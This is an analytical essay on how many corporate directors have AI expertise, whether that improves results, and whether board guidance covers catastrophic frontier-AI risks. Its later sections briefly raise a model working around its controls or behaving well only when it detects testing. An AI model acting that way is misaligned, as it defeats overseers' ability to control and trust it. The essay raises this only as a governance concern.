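Surveys record what people think their boards know, but analysts can also count the directors whom companies describe as having AI expertise. The published figures range from under 3% to 37%, partly because some are shares of directors and others are shares of companies.

In the latest count, more than a third of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, say at least one of their directors has AI experience. It is much less clear whether these directors make a difference. Companies whose boards know more about AI, or discuss it more often, tend to report better financial results, but this may be partly because companies that succeed with AI then recruit directors who know about it and discuss it more.

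### How analysts make the counts

Analysts count directors with AI expertise by reading company proxy statements. They check each director's biography, and the skills matrix if the company has published one, and record whether the company credits that director with AI experience. The count reflects what companies choose to tell their shareholders, because nobody interviews or tests the directors.

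Companies may overstate a director's weak AI credentials or fail to highlight strong ones. *Enhancing AI Governance*, a study by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood from the index provider MSCI, notes that Martha Pollack, a computer scientist on IBM's board, once edited the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. IBM's 2025 skills matrix lists "Innovation and Emerging Technologies", so an analyst who searched it only for "AI" could have missed Pollack.

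Tufford and colleagues studied 14,528 people who served on the boards of 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed markets between December 2021 and June 2025. They used three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 to check each person's biography against a written definition of AI expertise, and took the majority result. This method identified 286 experts, or 2% of the directors.

MSCI's analysts then checked 254 randomly chosen biographies by hand and estimated that GPT-5 was 97% accurate. This is weak evidence that the model can identify experts, because if 2% of directors are experts, a program that labelled everyone a non-expert would be 98% accurate. The sample also probably contained only five or six experts, too few to show how well the model finds them. The researchers found no biography for 21% of the directors and classed them all as non-experts, so the true share of experts may be higher.

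### Shares of directors and shares of companies

*Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026), by the accounting firm EY, reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies credited at least one director with AI experience in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. Over the same period, the share of S&P 500 directors with such experience rose from 1% to 5%.

These figures are consistent. The average S&P 500 board has 10.6 members, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), so 500 companies have about 5,300 seats. Five per cent of the seats is 265, and 37% of the companies is 185, so companies with any AI-experienced directors have about 1.4 each on average, or between 1.3 and 1.6 if we allow for rounding.

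By the same arithmetic, the share of companies with an expert on the board can be no higher than the share of directors who are experts multiplied by the average board size. It reaches that limit only if every expert sits on a different board.

The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. At most 29% of the companies could therefore have had an AI expert on their board. The press release contrasts the 2.7% of directors with the 83% of companies that disclosed AI as a risk. Comparing a share of directors with a share of companies makes the gap look wider than it is.

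One heading in the release implies that the 2.7% is a share of companies, which is very unlikely because it would mean only about 14 companies. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly One-Third of Large U.S. Companies Now Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2025) found an AI expert on 20% of S&P 500 boards in 2024, or about 100 boards. ISS-Corporate is an ISS subsidiary that sells governance services to companies.

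The difference between 2.7% and 5% of directors, about 120 seats, is harder to explain because the two counts are less than a year apart. S&P 500 boards appointed only 364 new independent directors in Spencer Stuart's latest annual count, and about 62 of them (17%) came from technology or telecommunications. Even if all 62 were AI experts, they would account for only about half the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from looser definitions of AI expertise or from companies adding AI to the biographies of existing directors.

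ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found at least one AI-skilled director at 481 (16%) of the 3,048 US companies it examined. Company size explains much of the gap between this figure and EY's 37%, because the ISS sample includes many companies much smaller than those in the S&P 500. If 185 of the 481 were in the S&P 500, as EY's figure would suggest, about 12% of the remaining companies had such a director. Smaller companies also tend to have smaller boards, so they have fewer seats that an expert could fill.

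ISS also reports that 128 of the 3,048 companies, or 4%, had two or more AI-skilled directors. The true figure may be slightly higher, because ISS counted these companies only in the five sectors with the most AI-skilled boards. In those sectors, about a third of the boards with any AI-skilled director had at least two.

| Count | Companies | Date of data | Share of directors | Share of companies with at least one |
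|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2022, 2023, 2024 | Not reported | 11%, just under 14%, 20% |
| Tufford and colleagues | 1,120 companies in developed markets | June 2025 | 2% (of everyone who served since December 2021) | 25% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | December 2025 | 2.7% | Not reported; at most 29% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | Not reported | 16% |
| EY | S&P 500 | July 2026 | 5% | 37% |

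ISS-Corporate and EY both found that 11% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise in 2022, so their figures can be read, with some caution, as a single trend from 11% to 37% in four years. Older figures are still being cited, though. In April 2026 Axios cited an unnamed "recent report" that 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise, which is closer to ISS-Corporate's figure for 2023 than to any newer figure.

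### What counts as AI experience

The term is used very loosely. EY also reviews the filings of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. In its 2025 review, 44% of the companies mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier (Niemann, 2025, *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*). Only 35% of the 80 companies reviewed said a director had AI expertise, while 15% listed it as something they sought on the board (Morrison, 2025, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*). Some did both, but the 44% also includes companies that only said they wanted an expert.

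Niemann found that directors' AI experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025) adds two examples from EY's work: running a company pursuing growth through AI, and sitting on an AI company's board.

Suppose a board has a former machine-learning researcher, a retired supermarket chief executive who introduced AI to forecast demand, and a lawyer with a certificate in AI ethics. The company could say that all three have AI experience, but each would notice different problems. The researcher might notice that management had tested a model on the wrong data, the chief executive might know why AI projects run over budget, and the lawyer might ask who could appeal against an automated decision.

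MSCI's definition is stricter. Tufford and colleagues counted hands-on work, senior roles, regulatory experience and directing investments in AI, as well as master's degrees and doctorates. They excluded bachelor's degrees and experience gained only by sitting on a board, but accepted executive-level professional certifications that explicitly address AI, so the lawyer might still qualify.

An earlier count, MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* (2024), estimated that 2.4% of directors in a global index were direct experts in AI. It found that "transferable" and "ancillary" expertise was more common, so including those categories would produce a much higher number from the same biographies.

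### New directors or new descriptions?

The reported number of directors with AI experience can rise because companies recruit experts or because they relabel existing board members. A New Zealand poll suggests that relabelling can have a large effect. The share of respondents who said their board had a dedicated AI expert rose from 5% in 2023 to 25% in 2024, while the share reporting members with "some knowledge" fell from 49% to 36%. We would expect that fall if many boards had reclassified the same people as experts.

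In *AI expertise on boards*, the Institute of Directors New Zealand suspects "skills inflation", arguing that AI experts would have had to fill nearly every new board seat. That is probably an overestimate, since S&P 500 boards each add about 0.7 new directors a year, and at that rate experts would need to fill about three in ten new seats. But even that share would be remarkably high, and different people may have answered the poll each year.

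Recruitment could in principle account for the growth EY found in the S&P 500. An increase from 1% to 5% of directors is roughly 210 seats. Boards probably made about 1,500 appointments in those four years, so it would have been enough for one new director in seven to have AI expertise. However, Niemann reports that most of the Fortune 100 companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies in the 2025 review did so for sitting directors.

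A company can add AI expertise to a director's biography without misleading anyone. The director may have built AI systems for years before shareholders cared, or may have learned about AI since joining the board. But rewriting the biography usually doesn't add to what the board knows.

MSCI's researchers tried to remove this effect by judging each director on their latest available biography and applying the result to the whole period, so a company couldn't raise its count by rewriting a sitting director's biography. The share of boards with an expert still rose from 15% to 25%, which is good evidence that boards did recruit some experts. However, directors who left in early 2022 have only biographies from before ChatGPT, when companies had less reason to mention AI. The model may have missed some experts among them, which would make the growth look larger than it was.

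Most companies don't seem to be planning to appoint AI experts to their boards. In The Conference Board's survey of executives, 21% said their company planned to add directors with dedicated AI or technology expertise, and 26% said it would focus on AI education for the board or on upskilling. Recruiting is slow in any case. Only half of S&P 500 boards appointed a new independent director in the latest year.

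### Do boards use the experts they have?

A board can appoint an expert and then give that person little to do. Tufford and colleagues tried to measure this by asking whether each AI expert met four further conditions:

- Independence: the director has no ties to management or to other interests, such as a controlling shareholder.
- Motivation: the director owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or the company has a policy on directors' share ownership.
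- Bandwidth: the director sits on fewer than four boards.
- Empowerment: the director leads the board or sits on a committee that handles audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk.

By mid-2025, 14% of boards had at least one "integrated" expert, the researchers' term for an expert who met all the conditions. Experts failed the empowerment condition most often. Since 25% of boards had an expert, 56% of the boards with an expert had integrated at least one, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that most boards that added AI expertise have not integrated it effectively.

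The conditions are also rough. An expert who chaired a technology committee could fail the empowerment test if that committee did not handle one of the listed subjects, even though it might be the best place to oversee AI. Investors who discussed the study with the researchers pointed out that European companies pay non-executives in shares less often than American companies do, which makes European non-executives look less motivated.

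Some of the same investors thought the minimum level of AI literacy across the whole board might matter more than having a specialist. One reason, according to the study, is that other directors may defer to an expert and stop doing their own checking. NACD's Blue Ribbon Commission had the same worry.

### How many companies disclose that the board oversees AI?

A board can oversee AI without having an expert, so analysts also count how many companies disclose board oversight. These counts vary even more:

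| Count | Companies | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | Full board or a committee oversees AI | 54% |
| Niemann | Fortune 100, 2025 | Company cites AI risk as part of the board's oversight of risk | 48% |
| Niemann | Fortune 100, 2025 | At least one committee is responsible for AI | About 40% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2024 | Committee oversight, a director with AI expertise or an AI ethics board | 31.6% |
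| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2024 | Full board or a committee explicitly oversees AI | 11% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Board-level oversight | 8% |

ISS-Corporate reports that a third of large companies disclose board oversight of AI, but it defines oversight generously. A company with one AI-experienced director would count even if nobody on its board were responsible for AI. Only 11% of all the companies studied explicitly gave that responsibility to the full board or a committee.

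The share of Fortune 100 companies with a committee responsible for AI rose from 11% to about 40% in a single year, so a count from 2024 is weak evidence about boards in 2026.

Large companies also disclose much more than small ones. If the 54 companies that Wenger found in the S&P 100 are among the 245 in ISS's count, the other 191 make up only about 6% of the remaining companies. The pattern among large companies extends to Europe. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Across the Board* found that 23 of the 50 largest companies there disclosed board oversight of AI.

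Many boards probably oversee AI without telling shareholders. Most directors in NACD's 2025 survey said their boards set aside time to discuss AI, but only 8% of the companies in ISS's count disclosed any board oversight of it. Disclosure is voluntary, and a small manufacturer whose audit committee spends an hour on AI may see no reason to mention it. However, NACD's respondents aren't a random sample of the companies ISS counted, and discussing AI once a year may not amount to much oversight.

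Only 9% of companies acknowledge having an AI policy, and ISS suggests that most are therefore adopting AI in a "policy vacuum". That goes too far, because a company may have a strict policy that it circulates only to staff. Disclosure can also make a company seem more attentive to AI than it is, since some of the disclosures in EY's review mentioned AI only as one item in a list of risks. Investors seem to recognise these limits, as few of those in ISS's 2025 survey considered disclosure a strong sign that a board understands AI.

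### Do companies with better-informed boards get better results?

Protiviti, a consulting firm, surveyed 772 people about their companies' returns on AI and their boards' agendas. In its report, *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), 63% of organisations with high returns on AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 29% of those with moderate returns and 13% with low returns.

Protiviti's announcement reverses the comparison, stating that boards that regularly discuss AI are significantly more likely to achieve strong returns. In the survey, 18% of respondents reported high returns, 27% moderate returns and 55% low returns. The published figures imply a strong association, with high returns at about 43% of organisations that discussed AI at every meeting and about 9% of the others.

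Protiviti's results don't show that more discussion would raise returns. The same person reported both the perceived returns and the board's agenda, so an enthusiastic director might exaggerate both. The low-return group also includes organisations that chose "still early days", and a board has little reason to discuss AI at every meeting when the company has barely begun to use it.

Reverse causation could explain a link between high returns and boards that discuss AI or have a director with AI expertise. If a bank's fraud-detection system saves it $50 million, the board will want to hear about the system, approve its extension to other products, and perhaps recruit a director who understands it. A survey taken afterwards would find high returns, frequent discussion and an expert on the board, even though the savings came first.

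Other differences between companies could also produce the pattern. In Protiviti's survey, AI was on the agenda at every meeting for 26% of boards overall, but for 55% in technology, media and telecommunications and four in ten at large organisations. These companies may also have better data and more engineers, which would raise their returns whatever their boards discussed. Even if discussing AI did raise returns, that wouldn't show that boards need experts, because the survey measured how often AI was on the agenda and not directors' expertise.

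ISS compared directors' skills with company policies rather than profits. In the five leading sectors, companies with AI-skilled directors also tended to have formal AI policies. But ISS found 481 companies with an AI-skilled director and 275 with a policy, so at least 206 had a skilled director but no disclosed policy. It doesn't report how many companies had both. A company that writes detailed filings is more likely to mention both its directors' skills and its policies, which would create a correlation even if the directors had no influence on the policies.

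### The MIT figure

The most quoted result comes from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR). Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* reports that companies with "digitally and AI savvy" boards had an average return on equity (profit divided by the value of shareholders' stake) 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. Companies without such boards averaged 3.8 points below theirs.

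The researchers searched the biographies of 28,779 directors for 162 words and phrases connected with newer technologies. The directors served at 2,788 US-listed companies, each with more than $1 billion in revenue. The researchers called a board savvy if it had at least three savvy directors, and 26% of boards qualified.

Axios presented the result as evidence that an AI-savvy board is a major competitive advantage, and described the directors as "AI-literate". But the keywords also covered subjects such as privacy technology, and MIT's definition must be much broader than those used in the expertise counts. If 26% of boards had at least three savvy directors, at least 7% of all directors were savvy, compared with 5% in EY's count and 2% in MSCI's. Hardly any board in MSCI's study had three AI experts.

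Another reason for caution is that the link between board expertise and company performance depended on the keywords used to classify boards. In 2019, MIT CISR found that 24% of boards were digitally savvy and that their companies performed about 30% better on several measures. When the researchers repeated the analysis in 2024 with the same keywords, 72% of boards qualified, and the link with financial performance had disappeared. It returned when they revised the keywords to include newer kinds of AI.

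Woerner's explanation is that older digital skills had become normal and no longer set companies apart. This is plausible, but successful companies may also just be earlier to adopt fashionable technologies and to hire directors who mention them. In that case, a list of the newest terms would always pick out successful companies, even if the directors contributed nothing. Trying a second set of keywords after the first had failed also makes a chance finding more likely.

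The companies with savvy boards were also much larger. Their market value averaged $15.5 billion above their industry's average, while the other companies averaged $5.4 billion below. Comparing companies with their own industry removes some differences, but not this difference in size. The performance data also start in 2021, so some of the profits may have been earned before the savvy directors joined.

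MIT's most useful finding for boards may be that, in its 2019 study, companies with only one or two digitally savvy directors did no better than companies with none. One chair recalled that when the board had two such directors, they mostly talked to each other, but with three, digital technology became part of every discussion. If the same is true of AI, most S&P 500 boards with an AI-experienced director still have too few. But the evidence for a threshold of three has the same weaknesses as the rest of the research.

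### Studies closer to the question

Academic studies can deal with some of these problems by controlling for company size, industry and other differences. Few look at directors' AI expertise, so the closest evidence is about their expertise in digital technology and cybersecurity.

*Impact of CEO's digital technology orientation and board characteristics on firm value* (Filatotchev et al., 2023) examines how investors value S&P 500 companies whose chief executives emphasise digital technology. Monitoring by independent directors with digital expertise strengthened the link between that emphasis and the company's value, while monitoring by independent directors without such expertise weakened it. This suggests that investors find a chief executive's technology plans more credible when someone on the board can judge them, but it doesn't show that the plans turned out better.

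*The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm by examining data breaches at Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. It looked at chief executives who had worked in IT and boards with ties to technology firms, for example through a director who also sat on a technology firm's board. Both were associated with a lower likelihood of breaches at larger companies than at smaller ones, and the two effects reinforced each other.

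The result is encouraging, because customers bear much of the harm when criminals steal their data. But a tie to a technology firm is only a rough sign of expertise, and half of the finding is about chief executives. Companies may also recruit experts after an attack, so a simple comparison could find more breaches at companies with experts even if the experts help prevent them.

*Inexpert Supervision* draws on interviews with 20 directors, some with cybersecurity expertise and some without. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by the same researchers, reports that even well-intentioned directors without expertise often practised "symbolic oversight", which puts form over substance. For example, a director might ask every quarter whether the company had passed its security audit, hear that it had, and never ask what the audit left out.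 Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, but they support the concern that questions do little good when directors can't judge the answers.

The same problem could easily arise with AI, where technical answers are at least as hard to judge. On the evidence so far, it is reasonable to think that some expertise helps a board oversee AI, but there is no good estimate of how much it helps.

### Profit is a poor measure of safety

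Most of this research measures returns, profits or market value, which can improve while safety gets worse.

Suppose a director with AI expertise persuades a frontier developer's board to delay a model for six months because tests suggest that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The delay reduces the company's revenue and return on equity. If it also prevents an attack, nobody will see that it did. In a study like MIT's, this director would count as evidence that expertise doesn't improve return on equity. A director who used the same knowledge to help the company release the model early would look like a success unless the model later caused a disaster.

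## Do the frameworks cover catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

The main guides for directors focus on using AI and barely cover the catastrophic risks of developing frontier models. That is reasonable for guides written for retailers and banks, but a frontier developer's directors could follow every recommendation and still be unprepared for their most dangerous decisions.

Guidance that covered catastrophic risk would have to deal with at least six matters:

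- A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or another weapon that could kill very large numbers of people.
- The developer might lose control of a model, for example because the model works around the limits on what it may do.
- The developer needs to test models for dangerous capabilities, which means finding out what harm a model could help cause as well as how well it does its job.
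- Thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and then run it without the developer's safeguards.
- A model can be dangerous before its release, or without any release, if the developer's own staff and systems use it.
- Somebody needs the authority to stop a model's training or block its release.

### Four sets of guidance compared

In the table below, "treated" means the guidance explains a matter and what directors should do about it. "Mentioned" means it refers to the matter or to a smaller, everyday version, such as a purchasing agent that exceeds its instructions. "Absent" means it does neither. Ordinary performance tests don't count as tests for dangerous capabilities, because they measure only whether a system does its job.

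The marks for the World Economic Forum toolkit are based on its introduction and its modules on governance, risk, ethics, cybersecurity and directors' responsibilities, and the page numbers come from the governance module. Page numbers for the NACD guide by Sandlin and colleagues refer to a 23-page PDF. The AICD marks are based on the forewords to its 2026 guide and on Parts 1 and 2, which contain its advice on risk and oversight. The Deloitte marks are based on the questions for boards in its 2025 report.

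| Matter | World Economic Forum | Sandlin and colleagues | AICD | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Mentioned: whether people can override a system (p. 16) | Absent | Mentioned: agents that exceed their authority (pp. 25, 36) | Absent |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: a government institute tests new capabilities (p. 3) | Absent |
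| Theft of model weights | Mentioned: theft of algorithms (p. 14) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Models used only inside the company | Mentioned: systems under development or outside central IT (pp. 15, 17) | Mentioned: a map of AI tools in use (pp. 14, 16) | Mentioned: staff-facing systems (p. 29) | Mentioned: an inventory of AI use (p. 5) |
| Authority to stop training or release | Mentioned: fallback plans when systems fail (p. 17) | Mentioned: go/no-go decisions on pilots (p. 10) | Mentioned: approval of high-risk systems (p. 32) | Absent |

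None of the four frameworks treats any of the six matters, and 13 of the 24 entries are "absent". The marking is also generous. All four are marked "mentioned" for internal models only because a list of a company's AI tools would include those that customers never see. Even making such a list is uncommon. In a 2025 NACD survey that Sandlin and colleagues cite, only 21% of respondents said their boards had audited where the company was using AI.

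Glass Lewis's voting policy is not in the table because it sets rules for judging directors rather than topics for them to learn. None of the six matters would normally lead Glass Lewis to oppose a director, because it generally waits until shareholders have suffered material harm. A model can do alarmingly well on a test of biological knowledge, for example, before any shareholder has been harmed.

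### How close the nearest passages come

AICD comes closest to covering loss of control. It explains that an AI agent may do something its company never authorised because the instructions were unclear, the agent misread its goal, or it pursued the goal in an unintended way. Since agents can run day and night, their errors may build up for a long time before anyone notices. AICD suggests a written limit on the tasks an agent may perform, restrictions on what it can read or change, and a log of its actions.

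A frontier developer would need all of these for the agents its own engineers use. But AICD assumes that the agent makes mistakes and that the controls work. A developer's board also has to consider that a model might find a way around the controls, or behave well only when it can tell that someone is testing it, and logs that show no problems would not rule out either.

AICD also has a category that could cover biological weapons, "malicious or misleading use", but its examples are scams, misinformation, cyberattacks and price discrimination. Its table of controls includes red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but only to protect the company's own security.

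The World Economic Forum mentions the theft of algorithms in a single phrase of its governance worksheet, alongside the theft of data and other intellectual property. Theft of the car insurer's pricing model would let a rival copy its prices, while theft from a frontier developer could give a hostile government or a terrorist group a model with no safeguards. A director worried about this would probably turn first to the toolkit's cybersecurity module, but the Forum doesn't mention the theft of models there.

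The passages about stopping a system mainly concern systems that perform badly. Sandlin and colleagues want boards to see an explicit decision to continue or end each pilot, but they are worried about failing pilots. A frontier developer faces a harder decision about whether to stop a project that is going very well. The UK's Institute of Directors recommends more formal power for boards, in the form of a final veto over any AI system, but this is of little use if directors can't tell when to use it.

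### Newer guidance on AI and cyberattacks

Some guidance from 2026 does address one way frontier models could cause large-scale harm. In May, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, its banking and insurance regulator and its corporate regulator each published guidance on how AI raises the risk of cyberattacks. AICD reports that the main messages for boards included fixing software vulnerabilities quickly and tightly controlling the accounts with the most access.

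This is useful to a hospital group or an electricity company, because an attack on either could endanger many people. But it treats the company as a possible victim, so it would not help a developer's board decide whether to withhold a model because it is too good at finding vulnerabilities.

AICD's guide also opens with a foreword by an Australian minister, Tim Ayres, who describes a new government AI Safety Institute that tests and monitors emerging capabilities. A director could reasonably infer that dangerous capabilities are for the government to deal with, which is nearly true for most Australian companies.

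Other director associations may have gone further. The laws and safety frameworks that apply to frontier developers cover catastrophic risk more directly, and some of them give boards duties.

### What directors worry about

PwC asked US directors in 2026 which AI risks most concerned them as overseers, and let them choose up to three. Of 561 directors, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property. Another 44% chose significant investment without clear returns, and 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgement. (These groups overlap.)

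PwC's key findings list only these three answers, so they don't show whether directors could choose catastrophic harm or how many did. The three shares add up to 148 percentage points out of a possible 300, so if every director used all three choices, about half the choices went to other risks.

A low score for catastrophic harm would be hard to interpret anyway. A director of a restaurant chain limited to three choices would be right to pick cyberattacks over engineered pandemics, because the chain can do something about cyberattacks. The same answer from a director of a frontier developer would be much more worrying, but PwC's survey covers public companies in general.

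An Australian survey gives a similar picture. In late 2025 the Human Technology Institute, AICD's partner on its guide, surveyed 419 directors, senior executives and other decision-makers. Based on the results, AICD lists the risks that most concern boards:

- cybersecurity
- privacy and data governance
- outputs that are wrong or that nobody can explain
- effects on employees
- discrimination
- staff using AI tools without approval.

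All of these are risks of using AI. Respondents also named the roles primarily responsible for making sure that AI systems operate safely, lawfully and responsibly, and could name more than one. The chief executive was the most common answer, at 52.9%, while only 21.8% named the board.

In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 53% of respondents thought their organisations needed to adopt AI faster, up nine percentage points from 2024, and only 25% were satisfied with the pace. This doesn't show that directors are reckless, because a company can adopt AI faster without putting anyone's life at risk, as when a chain of garden centres speeds up its use of forecasting software.

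Respondents to the same survey could name several executives that boards talk to about AI, and 72% named the heads of information or technology, 52% the chief executive, and only 12% each the chief risk officer and the chief information security officer. Many smaller organisations have neither of these last two roles, which explains part of the gap. But at a frontier developer, people in those roles would be among the first for a board to ask about dangerous capabilities and stolen weights. A board that followed the usual pattern would hear mostly from the executives responsible for building and selling the model.

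### Putting the questions to a real decision

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology. This threshold is the level of capability related to novel chemical or biological weapons that calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose a director with no background in biology had the four sets of guidance and an hour with the executives who made the judgement.

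Several of the guides' points would help. Sandlin and colleagues treat pilots without predetermined thresholds for success as a warning sign. The director could therefore ask whether the company had decided, before it saw any test results, which ones would count as crossing the biology threshold. A company that decides afterwards can persuade itself that the convenient answer is right. The director would only have to remember that, unlike in a pilot, a high score is the bad result.

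Their warning about "circular governance" also applies when a developer writes its own threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. The director should then ask who outside the company has checked the work, and whether they saw the full results or a summary. AICD recommends outside assurance for similar reasons. The World Economic Forum calls for an independent review of a company's cyber-resilience every year, but a yearly review of dangerous capabilities would be too slow for a company that releases new models every few months.

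The World Economic Forum's governance worksheet includes giving AI teams a way to escalate problems with systems still under development. Here the director could ask whether anyone who worked on the biology tests disagreed with the conclusion, and how the board would have heard about it.

AICD says reports to the board should show where risks are emerging or increasing. "Not crossed" doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold. The director could ask how far the model's results were from it, and how far the previous model's were. If the gap is shrinking quickly, the board should decide now what it would do when a model crosses the threshold. However, the trend is a good guide only while capabilities rise steadily. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

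Other questions would be useless or even harmful. The share of pilots that go into full use and checks for bias between groups of customers have nothing to do with the decision. Deloitte's suggested question about the risk from competitors that use AI is sensible for a garden-centre chain, but at a frontier developer it mostly gives the board a reason to release the model sooner.

Fallback plans only partly address catastrophic risk. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can withdraw it and offer customers an older one. But the developer can't take back instructions the model has already given to someone who wants to make a weapon.

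The director would also need some questions that are in none of the four sets of guidance:

- How hard did the testers try to get the best out of the model? Poor instructions can make a capable model look harmless.
- Whom did the model help in the tests? It might add little to what a trained biologist can do but a lot to what a novice can do, or the reverse.
- Who inside the company was already using the model before the judgement, and with what safeguards?
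- If the next model crosses the threshold, who decides whether to stop, and can the chief executive overrule them?

A director could learn to ask these questions after a short briefing, but would probably need help from an independent biosecurity expert to judge the answers to the first two. So the existing guides would help a director find out whether the company had reached its judgement carefully, but would help much less in deciding whether that judgement was correct.

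### Should guides for ordinary companies cover this at all?

The best defence of the guides is that they are for companies that don't train frontier models, which is nearly all companies. In the Human Technology Institute's survey, 90% of organisations used AI or planned to, and AICD notes that every organisation depends to some extent on outside suppliers for AI. Many of the tools these organisations use run on models from a few developers, such as Anthropic and Google. A chapter on testing models for biological risks would not help most readers, and directors are already short of time.

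This is convincing up to a point. It is a little weaker for the World Economic Forum, which didn't present AI as a matter for users alone. When the toolkit launched in 2020, the Forum quoted Elena Alfaro of BBVA as saying that the power of AI calls for matching responsibility from "creators and users". But the toolkit is still mainly a guide for users, even though one of its authors came from IBM, which builds AI.

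Guides for ordinary companies could cover catastrophic risk by adding perhaps half a page to their advice on suppliers. AICD already tells boards to find out how a supplier's product has been tested before the company adopts it. A bank's director could also ask whether the developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results. One bank would have little influence over a frontier developer, but large customers that all asked the same question might have some.

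The second part of the defence is that general principles also apply to frontier developers. Their boards, like any other, need to set a risk appetite, make named people responsible and insist that bad news reaches them. The Mythos example supports this for escalation and independent checks, but the principle of setting a risk appetite applies poorly to frontier developers.

### Whose losses count?

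A company normally sets its risk appetite by asking how much it could lose. The responsibilities module of the World Economic Forum's toolkit gives failed experiments and service disruptions as examples of acceptable risks. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that management evaluate AI risk "in economic terms" so that it can choose the most effective controls.

This works when the company bears most of the harm, but it can fail badly at a frontier developer. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of after more safety work, but the early release carries a small chance of a disaster that would make the company worthless and do $10 trillion of damage in total.

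If the board counts only the company's losses, it should accept any chance of disaster below 0.4%, because 0.4% of $500 billion is $2 billion. Counting everybody's losses lowers the limit to 0.02%, because 0.02% of $10 trillion is also $2 billion. A limit of 0.1% would therefore look cautious for the company but be five times too high for the world. Customers might also benefit from the early release, which would justify a higher limit, but they would have to gain $38 billion to raise it to 0.4%.

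Real decisions are much less clear-cut, because nobody can estimate such a small chance precisely. But the example shows that a board could follow the usual advice on risk appetite perfectly and still make a terrible decision.

The guides do contain some material about interests beyond the company's own. The World Economic Forum tells boards to review how the company's AI plans would affect society, and its cybersecurity module says boards should hear about "industry/societal benchmarks" when they set their risk appetite. AICD says a company can set different risk appetites for different groups of stakeholders, and suggests that boards ask "We can, but should we?" about uses of AI that the law permits. A thoughtful board could build on this. But the guides don't explain what to do when a risk is good for shareholders and bad for everyone else, which is where a frontier developer's directors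 most need help.

One solution is to set a limit on harm to outsiders that applies regardless of the company's expected profit. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they set targets for the chance of a serious reactor accident. A developer's board could adopt such a limit voluntarily, but its investors might object that the company was giving up profits that a competitor would take.

### Can a board handle catastrophic risk?

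Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in late 2023 that the problem is too big for corporate governance, Board Agenda reported. Shortly before, OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back within a week under pressure from investors, including Microsoft.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way the profit motive erodes a company's social purpose. Tallarita wrote that an unusual governance structure might in principle prevent this, but that nobody had yet designed one that did. Tallarita also argued that if an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will already be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". Tallarita concluded that good corporate governance can help for a while, but that only governments can deal with catastrophic risk in the long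 run.

The OpenAI episode is only one case, but it is good evidence that a board may have the formal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to make the removal last. It is weaker evidence about how well boards judge dangerous models, because the directors said they removed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them.

Competition is another reason to agree with Tallarita. If one developer's board delays a dangerous model for six months, a rival may release a similar model in the meantime, and even a perfect board can't prevent that. A government can set a rule for every developer in its country, and governments together could set one for developers everywhere.

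Other researchers want stronger governance inside developers in the meantime. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that developers should have internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. The auditors would look for weaknesses in how the company manages risk, give directors a more accurate picture of it, and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers could bring the auditors under their influence, that audits would slow the company down, and that the benefit depends on the auditors' ability to spot problems.

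This would address several of the gaps in the Mythos example. An auditor could check whether the company had set its threshold in advance and whether anyone on the testing team disagreed. An audit wouldn't answer Tallarita's point about profit, because the board would still have to be willing to act on the auditor's findings.

The two positions overlap, because Tallarita also recommended changes inside AI companies, including limits on the power of both investors and executives, outside scrutiny of the board's decisions, and incentives for directors to pursue the company's social goal. The timing argument supports these changes. If a board can't act once a model is out of control, it has to act earlier, during training or before release, and the developer is the first to see the test results. Governments can require developers to share those results, but they will usually depend on somebody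 inside the company to recognise a problem and report it.

The disagreement is over how far to rely on boards. On the evidence so far, it would be unwise to treat stronger boards as a reason to delay public rules, or to neglect boards while those rules are incomplete.

Tallarita's advice on who should sit on these boards is also hard to reconcile with the pressure to appoint AI experts. Tallarita wants directors with more "cognitive distance", who see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. Many members of the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman were AI experts, which would have counted as a strength in a skills matrix, but Tallarita says that having so many experts may have left the board with too little cognitive distance.

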